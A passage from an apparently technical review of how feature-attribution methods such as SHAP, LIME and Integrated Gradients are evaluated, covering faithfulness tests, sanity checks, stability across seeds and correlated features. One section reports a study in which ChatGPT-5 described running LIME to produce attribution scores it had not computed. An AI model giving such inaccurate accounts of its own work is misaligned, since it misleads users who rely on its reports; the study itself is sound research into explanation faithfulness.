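Explanation B, for example, ranks features 2 and 3 highest. With only those features on, the classifier scores 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. With only features 1 and 4 on, it scores 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. B does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Deletion and insertion, which many papers report side by side, rank the three explanations in opposite orders. The metrics disagree even though the classifier is well behaved, in that switching a feature on never lowers its score.

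Explanation A gets a perfect infidelity score of 0 because it lists what happens when we switch off each feature by itself, which is what the test measures. If the test switched off all four features at once, the classifier's score would fall by 20. A's attributions add up to 18, so its infidelity would be 4, while any attribution that satisfied completeness would get 0. The choice of changes to the input therefore largely determines which method scores best.

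Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the explanations. Offering the set {A₁} as an explanation could mean that A₁ is necessary for the output or that it is sufficient. When both features are on and the rule is "A₁ or A₂", A₁ is sufficient but not necessary, so {A₁} gets a perfect score for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness. Under "A₁ and A₂" the results are reversed. An attribution can also be a third kind of claim, a forecast of score changes. "Faithful" means only that the claim is true, so we can't test an explanation until we know which claim is intended.

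To compare tests, the researchers break each one into three choices: which altered inputs to try, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. Eight common tests fit this scheme without any change in how they rank explanations. The researchers conclude that people should choose the test that fits the explanation's use rather than look for the most accurate one, because the tests aren't imperfect measurements of a single quantity. They illustrate this with the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants. They allow that some choices, such as what to put in place of a removed feature, may be partly a matter of measurement error.

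### Judging a classifier on damaged inputs

Nearly all these tests run the classifier on inputs with parts missing, so, like SHAP, they depend on unrealistic inputs. If greying out a dog's head lowers the score for "dog", the cause may be the unfamiliar grey patch rather than the missing head.

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). ROAR replaces the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with a uniform colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked pixels, a loss of accuracy should mean a loss of information. By this test, rankings from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than random ones. The methods that clearly beat random rankings were variants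 of SmoothGrad that average the squares of the noisy gradients or take their variance.

Retraining can make a correct attribution look wrong. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a model that uses only x₁, although x₂ would serve equally well. An attribution that assigns all importance to x₁ is correct. But if we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model uses x₂ and is just as accurate, so x₁ appears unimportant under ROAR. LOCO has the same weakness, because it also retrains without a feature.

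A later version for text, Recursive ROAR, deals with substitutes by computing new attributions after each round of removal and retraining, so x₂ is removed next. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong et al., 2022) identifies another flaw. The shape of the removed area can reveal the class, since a network can learn to recognise a bird-shaped hole. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with a noisy blend of the neighbouring pixels, which hides the shape and looks natural enough that ROAD skips the retraining.

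Another approach is to train the model from the start on inputs with parts removed. FunnyBirds (Hesse and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of computer-drawn birds, includes training images with a beak, a wing or another part missing, so the classifier has seen such birds before testing. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. During training, they replace a random share of the words, from none to all, with a "mask" symbol, and the model learns to fill them in. The model therefore learns that a mask means an unknown word. To find a word's attribution, they mask it and measure how far the score for the model's output falls.

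Madsen and colleagues require a faithful attribution to predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance, and they require the model to have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Occlusion with an arbitrary grey patch fails the second requirement. They report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A bank could not apply the proposal to a credit model it already uses without retraining the model. The proposal also does not resolve the ambiguity that Shanklin and colleagues describe, because masking one word at a time still gives each of two words a score of zero when either alone could produce the output.

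### The sanity checks of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that removes nothing from the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change a great deal in both cases. Plain gradients changed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's later layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed. Its sharp, convincing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no information about the classes.

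The checks became standard for new methods, but later drew criticism. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had influenced the results. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network can both produce maps that outline it, so similar maps don't prove that a method is unaffected by the network. On simple tasks they designed, some of the original conclusions no longer held.

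*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), by Binder and colleagues, identifies a problem with randomizing a network from the top down. When only the upper layers are random, strong signals from the intact lower layers still tend to dominate the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Scores that reward the largest change also favour noise, and meaningless maps beat established methods. In *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), Hedström and colleagues proposed repairs, including averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them and measuring whether the map becomes more disordered once all the weights are random.

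The original result against Guided Backpropagation has held up better than the use of the checks to rank methods. The checks can rule out a map as an explanation if it stays the same regardless of what the network learned, but they can't show that a map that changes is correct.

### Tests with known answers

Zhou and colleagues built datasets that force a classifier to use a particular feature. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species, 1,200 of each. For each experiment they took two species, relabeled each image positive or negative by coin toss, and altered part of every image labeled positive. The alteration was blurring, a change of brightness, a change of hue, noise, or a watermark. The birds now carried no information about the label, so a network could do reliably better than 50% only by using the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 got more than 95%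 of new images right.

For those 70, nearly all of the attribution should fall on the area where the alteration appears. This applies to the unaltered images too, because a missing watermark is evidence for the negative class. None of the five methods tested came close consistently. SHAP did best, giving the area 69% of its attribution on average. The area covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random map would have given it 40%. The methods tended to do better on images with a watermark than on those without. As the networks learned to rely on the alteration during training, the area's share of attribution rose clearly for SHAP with watermarks, but only slightly or erratically for most other combinations.

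Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the true labels, so that the birds again helped predict the label. With 80% of the labels intact, Shapley's formula gives the alteration at least 70% of the credit for a perfect network's accuracy. SHAP followed the expected pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This comparison is less direct, because SHAP divides up the network's score, while the expected shares are of its accuracy.

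They ran a similar experiment on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, and trained networks that use attention weights. The networks classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which they could do only by using the articles, since the labels were random. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs.

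Real datasets rarely contain such a clean shortcut, so these percentages may not apply to them. The researchers recommend first testing the method on a known shortcut. For example, before a hospital uses heat maps to check whether its X-ray model relies on artefacts, it can add an artefact to some images, train a model that has to use it, and see whether the maps highlight it.

The newer benchmarks come with exact numerical answers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods on three kinds of data:

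- Images: silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. The correct attribution for a wing is the fall in the score when the wing disappears.
- Time series: the outline of each silhouette, recorded as its distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points. The correct answers again come from removing parts of the bird.
- Tables: three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The network predicts whether 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) is above 0.6, and the correct attribution is the change in its score when a feature goes down by one step.

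The test measured how much each method's division of the credit overlapped with the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The table includes RISE, which averages the classifier's scores over many randomly masked copies of the input, and LORE, which fits a small decision tree around the input.

| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (size only) | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
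| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

The gradient's near-perfect result on tables is not very surprising, because the benchmark measures the effect of one small step, which is almost exactly a slope. Methods that compute contributions measure something else. When x₁ is at its maximum of 1, for example, it adds as much to the sum as it ever can, but the sine curve is flat there, so the benchmark's "correct" attribution is close to zero. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead calculates correct attributions relative to a baseline, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. It pairs datasets with models whose attributions are known in advance. A method could do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on the other without any fault in its design.

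KernelSHAP's failure on time series may partly reflect how it was set up. It treated each of the 1,251 points as a separate feature, although neighbouring points are nearly the same, and it used a small background set to save computation. Versions of SHAP that work with whole stretches of the series scored 0.39 and 0.42.

The image results are poor for every method, and a second measure reverses the order. LIME had the lowest overlap but separated relevant from irrelevant pixels best, with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. KernelSHAP scored 0.85 and the other methods between 0.50 and 0.57. LIME and KernelSHAP both first divide the picture into patches, which separates the bird from the background, but they then give the wrong shares to the parts of the bird. Even when the correct answer is known, the ranking of methods depends on how closeness to that answer is measured.

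*AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares methods on tabular data, also found that no method was best in every case. It recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy on the kind of data at hand rather than by its reputation.

### A test inside a language model

Researchers also apply attribution to features inside a model. At each layer, a language model represents a word as a long list of numbers, which are often hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature has one recognisable meaning, such as praise or a place name. The autoencoder can convert features back into the original numbers, so researchers can strengthen or weaken one feature and see how the language model's output changes.

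Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used this to check attributions against measured effects. They chose GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at its seventh layer. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the features whether a film review is positive. A linear probe was right 76% of the time.
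2. Keep the 116 features that have a nonzero weight in the probe and are active in at least 5% of reviews.
3. Compute each feature's attribution for the probe's score, averaged over 2,000 reviews.
4. Turn up each feature in GPT-2 and measure how far the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

They then computed two rank correlations across the 116 features. The first compares the sizes of the attributions with the sizes of the effects. The second includes the signs of both, so it tests whether features with positive attributions push GPT-2 towards "wonderful". They repeated the experiment with a small neural network as the probe.

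| Probe | Attribution | Match with size of effect | Match with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Slope × distance from baseline | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Asterisks mark results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. For the linear probe, SHAP gave some indication of which features had large effects, but none of the direction of those effects. The probe's weights indicated direction fairly well, but their correlation with effect size was not significant. With 116 features, these estimates are imprecise, and a correlation of 0.256 is compatible with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.42. SHAP's advantage over the weights on size is therefore much less certain than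 the weights' advantage on direction.

SHAP probably failed on direction because signed SHAP values tend to cancel out when averaged. For a linear probe, the average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in the 2,000 reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is largely random. The result is therefore mainly evidence against averaging signed SHAP values, and weaker evidence about SHAP for single reviews.

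Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on single reviews by switching off features in 100 of them. Across all features, each review's own SHAP values predicted the size of the effects far better than the averages did, with a mean correlation of 0.414 against −0.269. Many features are inactive in any given review, and switching those off has no effect, so the review's own values had this advantage simply because they reflected which features were active. Among active features only, the averages did slightly better on size, at 0.285 against 0.202, but the difference was not significant. The review's own values kept their advantage on direction, at 0.144 against −0.311, though 0.144 is still a weak correlation.

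In another check, they edited 100 pairs of sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They either added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a review, then tested whether the attributions identified the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, SHAP scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. There was a similar problem with Zhou and colleagues' heat maps when watermarks were missing, so attributions seem to be a better guide to evidence that is present than to evidence that is absent.

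Another limitation is that the attributions explain the probe, while the effects are measured in GPT-2's own output. The probe can use a feature that doesn't affect GPT-2's next-word prediction, and an attribution that described the probe perfectly would then look unfaithful. The results also depended on the choice of features. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no result survived correction.

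The methods' rankings for the neural-network probe agreed fairly well with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but matched the measured effects poorly. This result, though from one small model, is enough to show that agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right. It doesn't show how large these correlations would be in a modern language model, at another layer, with another autoencoder or on a task other than sentiment.

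### Language models' own explanations

Instead of using an attribution method, people can ask a language model which words mattered to its prediction. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such answers by removing the words the model had named as important and checking whether it could still make the same prediction. If the answer was faithful, the model should no longer be able to. The results varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation, so a good result in one setting did not guarantee a good result in another.

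Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared models' own explanations with attribution methods. The task was to decide whether two database records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. On ten datasets, they asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B to give an answer together with a score for every field or every word. The two attribution methods, both designed for this task, were LEMON, a version of LIME, and CERTA, which copies values from other records until the answer changes.

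The researchers measured faithfulness with a deletion curve. They removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked how quickly the model's matching accuracy fell. A smaller area under the curve indicates a more faithful explanation. The models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32, depending on the model and the prompt, while the attribution methods stayed below 0.1. Every difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gaps ranged from 0.05 to 0.25, so the best self-explanations were not much less faithful. Including ten worked examples in the prompt usually helped.

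Teofili and colleagues also prompted the models to explain how they had produced their numbers. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. ChatGPT-5's answers usually attributed the numbers to a run of LIME and quoted its formula for weighting the altered copies, but several called the values "illustrative placeholders". Claude's answers described a rule of thumb, scoring fields by whether the two records agreed on them, and stated that it had not run a formal method. Llama's explanation changed almost every time.

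The deletion test favours the attribution methods to some extent, because LEMON and CERTA choose features by changing the input and watching the output, which is close to what the test does. But the same models also did worse on a second kind of explanation that is easier to judge. When they proposed changes to a record's fields meant to reverse their answer, the changes worked 63% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 100% for methods designed for the task.

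Self-explanations take much less computation because they come with the answer, whereas LEMON and CERTA have to run the model many times. The researchers therefore combined the two approaches in a program called Ellmer. It uses three different prompts to get the most important features from the model, keeps the ones that come up most often, and runs the attribution method on those alone. Ellmer's explanations were nearly as faithful as those of the full methods, and it used between a hundredth and a tenth as much text.

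## How stable are attributions?

An attribution can change because the program that computed it was imprecise. It can also change because the classifier, the input or the question changed, in which case an attribution that stayed the same would be wrong. For example, if a bank retrains its credit model and the new model depends on savings instead of income, a good attribution should change too. A measurement of stability therefore means little unless we know what else changed between the attributions being compared.

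### Sampling noise

The clearest errors come from methods that use random samples. KernelSHAP's background rows are often a random sample, so a new seed can change the attribution. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant whom a credit model refused with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another put savings, the checking account and credit history at the top.

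That example is extreme even for its own dataset. Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, using 100 background rows each time. For a neural network trained on the same credit data, the overall leading feature came first in about 96% of the runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit dataset, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Choosing the background rows more carefully lowered this only to 32.0%.

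The contributions themselves changed very little between runs. Almost every pair of runs differed less than two randomly generated attributions typically do, although that is a lenient test. When several features have similar contributions, a tiny error can change their order.

More samples usually make attributions more stable. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one network with 30 features, and counted a pair of features as unstable if their order flipped more than 10% of the time. The share of unstable pairs, out of 435, fell from 11% with 50 background rows to 4% with 200. TreeSHAP is exact, so it avoids this noise if the background data stay the same.

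LIME has sampling noise too. *Automated leukemia detection from microscopic images using deep transfer learning* reports an overlap of 0.77 to 0.82 between the top patches from different LIME runs on its networks. Two lists of nine patches with eight in common would score 0.8 on this scale.

Reducing the noise can make attributions less accurate. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the background rows with the centres of clusters in the data. The attributions then varied much less from run to run, but they were further from those computed with the full data. For a decision tree, the top three features differed from that reference by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows. Using cluster centres in effect changes the baseline, so SHAP estimates a slightly different quantity.

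### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani and colleagues called an explanation fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but a very different explanation. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) gives this definition in its review of earlier work. Smilkov and colleagues had seen something similar in photographs, where noise too faint to notice changed a pixel's gradient a lot.

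An unstable attribution may be the fault of the network rather than the attribution method. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to the pixel values of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With a limit of 0.06, it misclassified 85%. Although the copies looked like the original to a person, the network responded to them differently, so a faithful attribution should have changed.

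Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them nearly the same score for the predicted class. They then measure the average distance between the attributions of similar inputs. This test is fairer, but it can still penalise correct attributions. Suppose the score is |x|. The inputs −0.01 and 0.01 are close together and have the same score, but the slope is −1 at the first and +1 at the second, so their gradient attributions differ even though both are correct. By contrast, the contribution of x, measured from an average score of 0.5, is −0.49 at both points.

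A sensitivity can change sign where a contribution stays the same. Fokkema and colleagues proved that some of this instability is unavoidable for any attribution that must always point towards a helpful change.

### Changing how a feature is recorded

Data engineers often replace exact ages with age bands, usually for reasons unrelated to explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested how this affects SHAP and LIME. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether somebody earns over $50,000. The forest then stayed unchanged, but the software replaced each age with a typical value for its band, such as 29 for everybody under 41, before passing it to the forest. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people under each of six sets of bands.

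The table shows the median change in the attribution for age from grouping ages into bands, divided by the median change from rerunning the same explainer on the original ages with a new seed. A value above 1 means that the grouping changed the attribution more than sampling noise did.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
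| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

The largest of the six figures, 59, is high partly because KernelSHAP had so little noise in this experiment. Age's contribution moved by about 2 percentage points of probability, while the noise was about 0.04 points. Ten equal-width age bands, which shift nobody's age by more than about four years, moved the contribution by only 0.12 points.

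LIME's lower ratios don't show that it is more reliable. Its sampling noise was several times that of KernelSHAP, and noise hides small effects. SHAP's completeness also means that when the score changes, at least one contribution usually has to change, while LIME's slopes can stay the same.

Most of the change in the SHAP values was not an error. Patel proved that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same result here as it would for the original forest if everyone, including the people in the background data, really had the new ages. With three equal bands, the forest receives a 20-year-old's age as 29, so SHAP correctly explains the score of a 29-year-old. It would be wrong to read the result as a statement about being 20.

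The usual checks would not have revealed the change. With three equal bands, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of the people, and the forest's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people by income, fell from 0.914 to 0.910. Yet for 94% of the people, the predicted class stayed the same while age's contribution moved by more than nearly all of the sampling noise. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately, for example to make a biased model look harmless.

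### Why one stability number isn't enough

The features' rankings hardly changed in Patel's experiment. The median rank correlation between the old and new orders was at least 0.979 for every set of bands, where 1 means an identical order. Somebody who measured only rank correlation would call these explanations stable. Hwang and colleagues had the opposite result, with steady contributions and changing ranks. A small example with three features shows how both can happen:

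| Contributions before | Contributions after | Rank correlation | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.051, 0.050, 0.049 | 0.049, 0.050, 0.051 | −1 | 0.002 |

In the first row, the leading feature loses half of its contribution but still ranks first. In the second row, the order reverses even though the contributions change only slightly.

The correlation over all the features can also be high when the feature that matters has changed rank. In Patel's model, which had 12 features, if one feature moves two places and the two it passes move one place each, the rank correlation is still 0.979. With three equal bands, age moved at least one place in SHAP's ranking for 80% of people.

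The right measure of stability depends on how people use the explanation. A lender that sends applicants a list of their top four features needs a stable ranking, while an auditor who wants to know whether age mattered a lot or a little needs stable contributions. In both cases it helps to report the sampling noise too, as Patel did. Without it, the changes in LIME's results would have looked like effects of the age bands, even where rerunning LIME changed the results more than the bands did.

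### Retraining the model

Training a neural network involves several random choices, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, often with nearly the same accuracy. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one random element in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They compared the attributions of networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On tabular data, the attributions generally agreed least when the initial weights varied, but on images it mattered less which element varied.

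Retraining can change attributions far more than sampling noise does. When Caraker and colleagues trained 20 small networks on a breast cancer dataset, 87% of the pairs of features were unstable, compared with 11% from rerunning KernelSHAP on a single network. But that dataset has only 569 cases, and more data leave less room for equally good models to differ. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on their two smaller datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, and that sampling caused more on two with about 45,000.

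Much of the instability across random seeds reflects real differences in how the trained networks weigh the features, and attributions should show those differences. This is still a problem for users, because the explanation they get depends on an arbitrary seed.

Fixing the random seed makes a feature ranking repeatable but no less arbitrary. With its random sampling switched off, XGBoost trains the same model every time, so Caraker and colleagues got 50 identical rankings. When they instead trained each model on a different 80% of the data, the order of 45 feature pairs became unstable.

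### The theorem on correlated features

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can fully solve this problem. They consider a set of models, each of which assigns an importance to every feature, such as its average SHAP value. They define three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model assigns more importance to feature j than to feature k, the ranking for that model puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
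- **Complete:** for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, so there are no ties.

(This is not the completeness property of SHAP.)

The theorem applies when equally good models rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose one model assigns more importance to a tumour's perimeter than to its area, and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say the perimeter. If the ranking is stable, it also puts the perimeter first for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. Putting the area first would make it unfaithful to the first model instead. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

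Correlation between features makes such pairs of models likely, although the proof doesn't depend on it. When two features carry almost the same information, a model can rely on either one and predict equally well. A single disagreement between two models is enough to violate this strict definition of stability, so the theorem doesn't show how often rankings change in practice.

Caraker and colleagues measured how often this happens by training 50 XGBoost models on the breast cancer data and ranking the features by average SHAP value. Two measures of the size of the largest cell nuclei, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped 48% of the time, out of a possible maximum of 50%. The researchers used TreeSHAP, so each ranking correctly described its own model. But part of the variation came from the data, because each model's random seed also changed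 the split between training and test cases. Of the 435 feature pairs, 162 were unstable, but only 102 were unstable when the split stayed the same.

Correlation alone is not enough to make attributions unstable. Another pair of features in the same data, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important than the other. In a set of real Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable.

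Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found instability in 68% of them. In their introduction, they overstate this result by describing it as a change in the most important feature. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least 3 of 20 models ranked some pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest, even if both features were near the bottom of the list.

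The top feature can change from one model to another. In a simulation of loan applications, five of the features were correlated forms of income, such as salary and bonus. Among the refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which involves training many models with different seeds and averaging each feature's importance over them. Two equally useful features should then receive about equal importance, and the researchers report them as a tie. On simulated data with correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

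It worked much less well for the two most unstable features in the breast cancer data:

| Models averaged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 45% | 47% | 44% | 45% | 30% | 0% |

The zero in the last column is not good evidence of stability. There were only 50 models, so every average over 50 of them includes the same models and the difference has to be zero.

Caraker and colleagues also give a formula for the number of models needed to get the order right 95% of the time:

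M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features, and σ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. For this pair Δ/σ is about 0.15, so M is about 120. By the same reasoning, an average over 50 new models would still put the features in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Reporting the pair as tied would be more honest than training another 70 models to separate them.

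Averaging gives up completeness, since the ranking now contains ties. It also gives up faithfulness to any particular model. Suppose a bank's model relies almost entirely on salary, while others trained in the same way rely on bonuses. The average would show the two as equally important, which is true of the training method but false of the bank's model. An applicant or auditor needs the attribution for the model in use. For such cases, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning about their instability.

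Averaging over seeds also leaves open which type of model to use. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values between models that made the same predictions, using 93,510 pairings across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. Models of the same type agreed much better than models of different types, such as a tree ensemble and a linear model. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove the difference when features interact, because a linear model can't represent the interaction.

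"The same predictions" here means the same class, though the scores may differ. For example, two models can both refuse an applicant, one with a score of 0.55 and the other with 0.95. SHAP usually explains the score. Given the same background data, two models with the same score for every possible input would have identical SHAP values. The disagreement therefore shows that the models' scores differ for at least some inputs, even though their decisions match.

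### The disagreement problem

Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction by the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods on four datasets, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlations were below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that 84% of the practitioners in Krishna's study had encountered conflicting explanations. They had no standard way to resolve the conflicts and relied on rules of thumb.

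Later measurements show that the size of the disagreement depends on what we compare. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a credit-risk model. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, and the methods ranked 20 of the 28 pairs of these features in the same order, compared with 14 expected by chance. But LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The two methods would therefore largely agree if a bank used the explanations as an unordered shortlist, but contradict each other if it reported only the main reason.

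The tools that explain cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most", according to Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (August 2026). The article is based on da Silva's *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (2026), which compared heat maps from GradCAM, GradCAM++, SHAP and two versions of LIME for three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph nodes.

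The maps overlapped more than the article suggests. Da Silva measured overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, and the averages for pairs of methods ran from 0.52 to 0.71. Two unrelated maps that each covered half of the image would score 0.5, so the lower figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the maps highlighted. The main conflict in the study was over which method was best. GradCAM++ matched the pathologists' outlines most closely, while SHAP did best when da Silva removed or restored pixels. These tests measure different qualities, so the disagreement is between criteria, as with the faithfulness tests described earlier.

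Different attribution methods often answer different questions, as Koenen and Wright found for gradient-based methods, so much of the disagreement between them is not error. Methods also differ in how they remove features, and *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this matters when features are correlated, even for a feature with a simple linear effect.

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking for such differences before calling a disagreement real. The user first checks that both methods explain the same score and divide the input into the same features. The user then compares their baselines and how they remove features, and estimates each method's sampling error by running it with many more samples. If the methods still differ, the disagreement is real. A saliency map and KernelSHAP would fail these checks immediately, because a saliency map gives slopes and KernelSHAP gives contributions.

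The attribution method can determine which model looks more stable. Elangovan and Ting trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. The table shows the overlap between the two maps on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
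|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

InceptionV3 looks the most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about how stable a model's explanations are has to name the method. They treat high overlap as a good sign, but fine-tuning changes a network's weights, and nobody knows how much the maps should have changed with them. ResNet50V2's low scores could mean that its explanations are unreliable, or that it learned to use different parts of the X-ray.

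## Do attributions show what matters in the world or only in the model?

A model that forecasts drownings might rely on ice-cream sales, because both rise in hot weather. A large attribution for ice-cream sales would accurately reflect the model's reliance on them, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* to warn against reading a model's behaviour as cause and effect.

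To conclude that a feature causes the outcome because the model uses it, we have to assume that the feature is statistically related to the outcome and that the relation is causal. In the ice cream example, only the second assumption is false. The first can be false too, because a good model may need a feature that is statistically unrelated to the outcome.

### A useful feature that predicts nothing

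Suppose a label z is +1 or −1 equally often. One sensor picks up both z and noise H, so X₁ = z + H. A second sensor picks up only the noise, so X₂ = H. The noise is independent of z and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

A classifier with the score X₁ − X₂ recovers z exactly, so it is always right. With X₁ alone, the best classifier is right 69% of the time. With X₂ alone, no classifier can do better than chance. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor, because a model can use it to suppress the noise in another feature.

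The table shows what some common measures give each feature. The baseline for the contributions is the average input, where both features are 0.

| Measure | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution when z = 1 and H = 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Contribution when z = 1 and H = −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 10 | 8 |
| Fall in accuracy after shuffling | 50 points | 36 points |
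| Covariance with the label | 1 | 0 |

Because the score is linear, Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP give the same contributions. Both inputs in the table have a score of 1, but X₂'s contribution is negative for one and positive for the other. The sign depends only on the noise. Conditional SHAP also credits X₂, giving it 0.18 for the first input and 0.62 for the second.

When we shuffle X₂, the classifier subtracts another case's noise, and its accuracy falls to 64%. Unlike feature c in the earlier example, which had no importance for accuracy, X₂ makes the predictions much better, even though it has no relation to the label by itself.

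### The case against crediting suppressors

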